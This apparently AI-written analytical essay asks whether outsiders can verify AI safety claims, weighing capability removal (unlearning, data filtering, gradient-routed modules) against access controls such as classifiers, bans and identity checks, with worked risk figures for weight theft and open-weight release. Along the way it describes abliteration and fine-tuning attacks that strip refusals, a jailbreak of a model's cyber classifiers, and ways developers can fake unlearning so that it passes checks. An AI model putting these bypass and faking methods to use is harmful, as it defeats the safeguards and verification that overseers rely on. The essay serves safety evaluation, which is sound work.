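The best reply is that the premise concerns how much to believe a claim, which is a separate question from the size of a risk. The outsider in the example is right to be more confident in the removal. The $7.6 million figure depends on a guessed 10% chance, and it would fall to $0.76 million if the chance were 1%. That uncertainty is a good reason to ask for better evidence about the classifiers rather than ignore them.

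I think the premise survives as a rule about belief, with one exception.

 A precise claim that employees could contradict, made under threat of a large fine, deserves some belief even before anyone checks it.

### Can outsiders check that a capability is gone?

Proud and Fram give an exact definition of successful removal, which makes the difficulty easy to see. In slightly simplified form, it has two conditions:

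- damage to other abilities ≤ ε
- max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over every attack a within a budget B and every question format f

Here θ is the edited model, a(θ) is the model after an attack, and M_f is its score on the removed skill when the tester uses format f. The highest score that any attack within the attacker's budget can produce must stay below the threshold τ. An outsider can measure the score after each attack they try, but the highest of those scores is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

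Resistance to one attack may also be weak evidence of resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained models to withstand abliteration, an attack that edits the weights to erase the internal signal behind refusals. Under that attack, the models still refused 89% to 99.9% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training never refused. But eight steps of fine-tuning removed most refusals in both groups. The experiment tested refusal rather than capability removal, but a tester who had tried only abliteration would have greatly overestimated the models' resistance to attack.

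A dishonest developer makes the check harder still. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that model providers could evade unlearning checks while keeping the information. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked unlearning in image classifiers in two ways. To fake forgetting a whole category, they changed only the last layer, so the model gave confused answers about images it still recognised internally. To fake forgetting particular images, they intercepted those images and returned answers typical of images the model had not been trained on. The fakes passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

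Zhou and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity before and after the supposed unlearning. This check was right about 95% to 99% of the time on average and rejected over 99% of the fakes. But it requires both the original and the edited model, and a trusted environment to run them in. The work also concerns the influence of particular training images, a narrower question than whether a language model can help make a weapon.

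Outsiders seldom have even a good description of what a developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

Defenders of the argument can reply with the weaker premise that outsiders can test how much effort it takes to restore a capability, rather than whether it is absent. Proud and Fram point out that no change to a model's weights can make recovery impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The realistic aim is to make recovery take a lot of effort. Outsiders with the weights can test this themselves by attacking the model. Each successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort needed, and serious failed attempts are evidence, though never proof,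 that it is high.

The revised claim also has to account for documents and tools that an attacker can give the model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about a hazardous text when they were given it, so a test without documents or tools overestimates the effort needed by an attacker who has both.

### Can outsiders check access controls?

The third premise is too strong. Outsiders at Amazon discovered a failure in Fable 5's cyber classifiers, and US government researchers tested the fix. Anthropic then opened a programme for researchers to submit more cyber jailbreaks, and promised government partners it would share new safeguards for independent testing. Auditors with access inside a company can check more. For example, they can use complete logs to confirm how quickly staff review flags.

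But failures become public mostly when people choose to report them, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason not to. Small differences in published figures can also matter. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in "over 99%" of cases, while CyberScoop reported 99.9%. At exactly 99%, ten times as many attempts would get through as at 99.9%. Readers cannot work out which figure is closer without the test prompts.

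The remaining difference in verifiability is one of degree. An outsider with the weights can test whether a capability was removed by trying anything an attacker could, on a model that stays the same. A claim about how well deployed access controls work depends on what unknown people did to a system that the developer keeps changing. Outsiders can check the rules, the settings and some of the records, but not the share of misuse that the controls stopped.

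### When other things are not equal

Removing a capability can also damage useful skills. Proud and Fram tried to remove the ability to write working Perl programs while keeping the drop in Bash, another programming language, below ten percentage points. In three of the five runs that edited every layer, Bash fell by more than that before Perl reached the target. They then added Bash to the material that the training was supposed to protect, but the same thing happened in all five new runs.

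Filtering the training data has a similar drawback. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a choice between leaving in some dangerous text and discarding text useful for general abilities. In its experiments on Wikipedia, a weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

Sometimes the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous. Wybitul gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need the answer, as do people trying to make a virus that evades immunity, so removing the knowledge from a model denies it to both. Under Wybitul's proposal, users would verify their identity for moderately risky topics, at under $2 each, and show a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. Even a crude system that required verification for every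 question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85% of queries. But this estimate only measures inconvenience, and an outsider would still need to know how often people got through with borrowed or forged credentials.

Developers can also change access controls after release, whereas they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Being able to change the controls helps when somebody finds a new attack, but developers can loosen them just as easily.

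The best answer to these costs is removal that a developer can reverse for particular users. Roland and colleagues developed a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It works in four steps:

1. The developer labels the training text by subject, such as general text, virology or cybersecurity.
2. Each layer of the model gets a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject.
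3. Virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the core only some of the time, so specialised knowledge tends to collect in the module.
4. The service switches the module off for ordinary customers and on for approved virologists.

In models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM came close to the results of training a separate filtered model for each group of users. With five groups, it needed about a fifth of the training compute. It did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training text. With the relevant modules off, GRAM models predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while filtered models did about as well as one that had completed 85%.

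At 60%, the capability is still far from absent, although part of that figure reflects general language skill. The study's fine-tuning attacks used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a bigger attack to restore some of the ability. They also acknowledge that harmful and useful capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap heavily.

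With GRAM, an outsider would check whether the virology module was on for a given customer, instead of what share of dangerous requests a classifier caught. This is still an operational claim, but it concerns a software setting that a witnessed log or hardware attestation could record. Neither would show that the approved customers should have been given access.

### An open-weight model

Once people can download a model, the developer has almost no access controls left to offer as evidence of safety. The only safety argument an outsider should then consider accepting is that the capability has been removed. The outsider should trust that removal only against attacks that take no more effort than testers have already put into defeating it.

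The answer depends on how the capability is removed. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". There is better evidence for filtering data before training, but the attacks used to test it were cheap. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, the 17-hour attacks by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $136 each. Clymer and colleagues cap a novice attacker's budget at $30,000, which would buy about 220 times as much computing. More computing doesn't help an attacker who lacks suitable text or skill, but a developer should test against attacks costing well over $136 before making a release it cannot undo.

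Proud and Fram think open-weight models are not yet capable enough for this kind of removal to be critical, but they may be underestimating the risk. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that open models tended to be six to twelve months behind closed ones. By then, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If the same gap applies to dangerous abilities, open models would have reached that level by about August 2026.

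### A hosted model whose weights might be stolen

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the model becomes something like an open-weight one, but only for the thief and anyone the thief shares it with. The stolen copy runs without the classifiers and bans on the developer's servers, but any capability removal carries over because it was made in the weights. The claim that nobody will steal the weights also depends on the developer's operations, and outsiders can check it only in part.

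The invented developer from the discussion of bans shows how much this can matter. With its filters and its strongest bans, it expects $115 million of added damage a year, within its limit of $150 million. With no safeguards, the figure is $990 million. Suppose that a theft would give every attacker the unguarded model, and let q be the chance of a theft:

115 + q × (990 − 115) ≤ 150, so q ≤ 4%

Even if everything the developer says about its bans is true, it stays within its limit only if the chance of theft is at most 4%.

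Now suppose removal cuts the chance of success with an unguarded model from 10% to 3%. The added damage falls to $27.5 million with the access controls and $290 million without them:

27.5 + q × (290 − 27.5) ≤ 150, so q ≤ 47%

The developer could be badly wrong about its security and still stay within the limit. But a thief can fine-tune the model, so the 3% has to hold after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning restored the full 10%, the highest acceptable chance of theft would be about 13%.

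An outsider assessing the risk of theft should give more credit to the removal argument, provided that testers could fine-tune an unguarded version of the model. A tester who could only send prompts to the hosted service has not tested what a thief could do. Access controls still deserve some credit for the period before a theft. Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the risks that auditors should examine.

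### A hosted model that defenders need

Finding a flaw in software is the first step both in repairing it and in exploiting it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. If Anthropic removed that ability, outsiders could test whether it was gone, but the defenders who wanted Mythos would lose their reason to use it.

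Here outsiders should credit only the parts of the access-control argument that have evidence behind them. There is evidence that Fable's classifiers resist the attacks skilled outsiders have tried, but none that misuse is rare. The stakes are high because a public model with easily bypassed safeguards could itself be a national security risk, as Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out.

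The export controls of June 2026 also revealed a limit of identity checks. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. When Fable 5 came back, its new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, which CyberScoop expected to make defensive work harder. Approved US organisations regained access to the less restricted Mythos 5. Axios reported that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own cyber-capable models.

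Limiting a model's functions may offer a middle ground between removing a capability and guarding access to it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests research on restricting general-purpose models to specific defensive tasks, a limit that outsiders could test. It also warns that open-weight models have sometimes rivalled closed ones, so controlling access may require cooperation from the companies that run such models as well as from the developers.

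### Using both

A capability limit can reduce how much an outsider has to believe about access controls. In the invented example, ignoring theft, the developer stays within $150 million if its safeguards slow attackers by a factor of at least 62.5 × P, where P is the chance of success with an unguarded model. The filters alone slow attackers by a factor of 2, so any further slowdown has to come from the bans.

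| Chance of success with an unguarded model | Slowdown needed | Waiting time that bans must add per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.25 | 1.4 days |
| 5% | 3.1 | 0.4 days |
| 3% | 1.9 | None; the filters are enough |
| 1.6% or less | None | None; no safeguards needed |

If the chance is 3%, the outsider no longer has to know how quickly banned users return, which is one of the hardest things to check. But capability tests usually support only a range of estimates. If the chance could be anywhere from 2% to 6%, the slowdown needed could be as high as 3.75, and the bans would matter again.

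The two measures can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. If a model lacks some hazardous knowledge, an attacker may have to paste in a document that contains it, which the input classifier could detect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer hosting a filtered model could let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. Fable 5 already combines the two measures more simply by sending blocked requests to a weaker model, whose abilities outsiders can test directly.

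This protection fails when an attacker can both supply the missing knowledge and avoid the classifiers, as someone who stole the weights could. Anthropic's contractor platforms came close to this during the gap in their biological filters, when the only protections left in the model were its refusal training and the limits of its ability.
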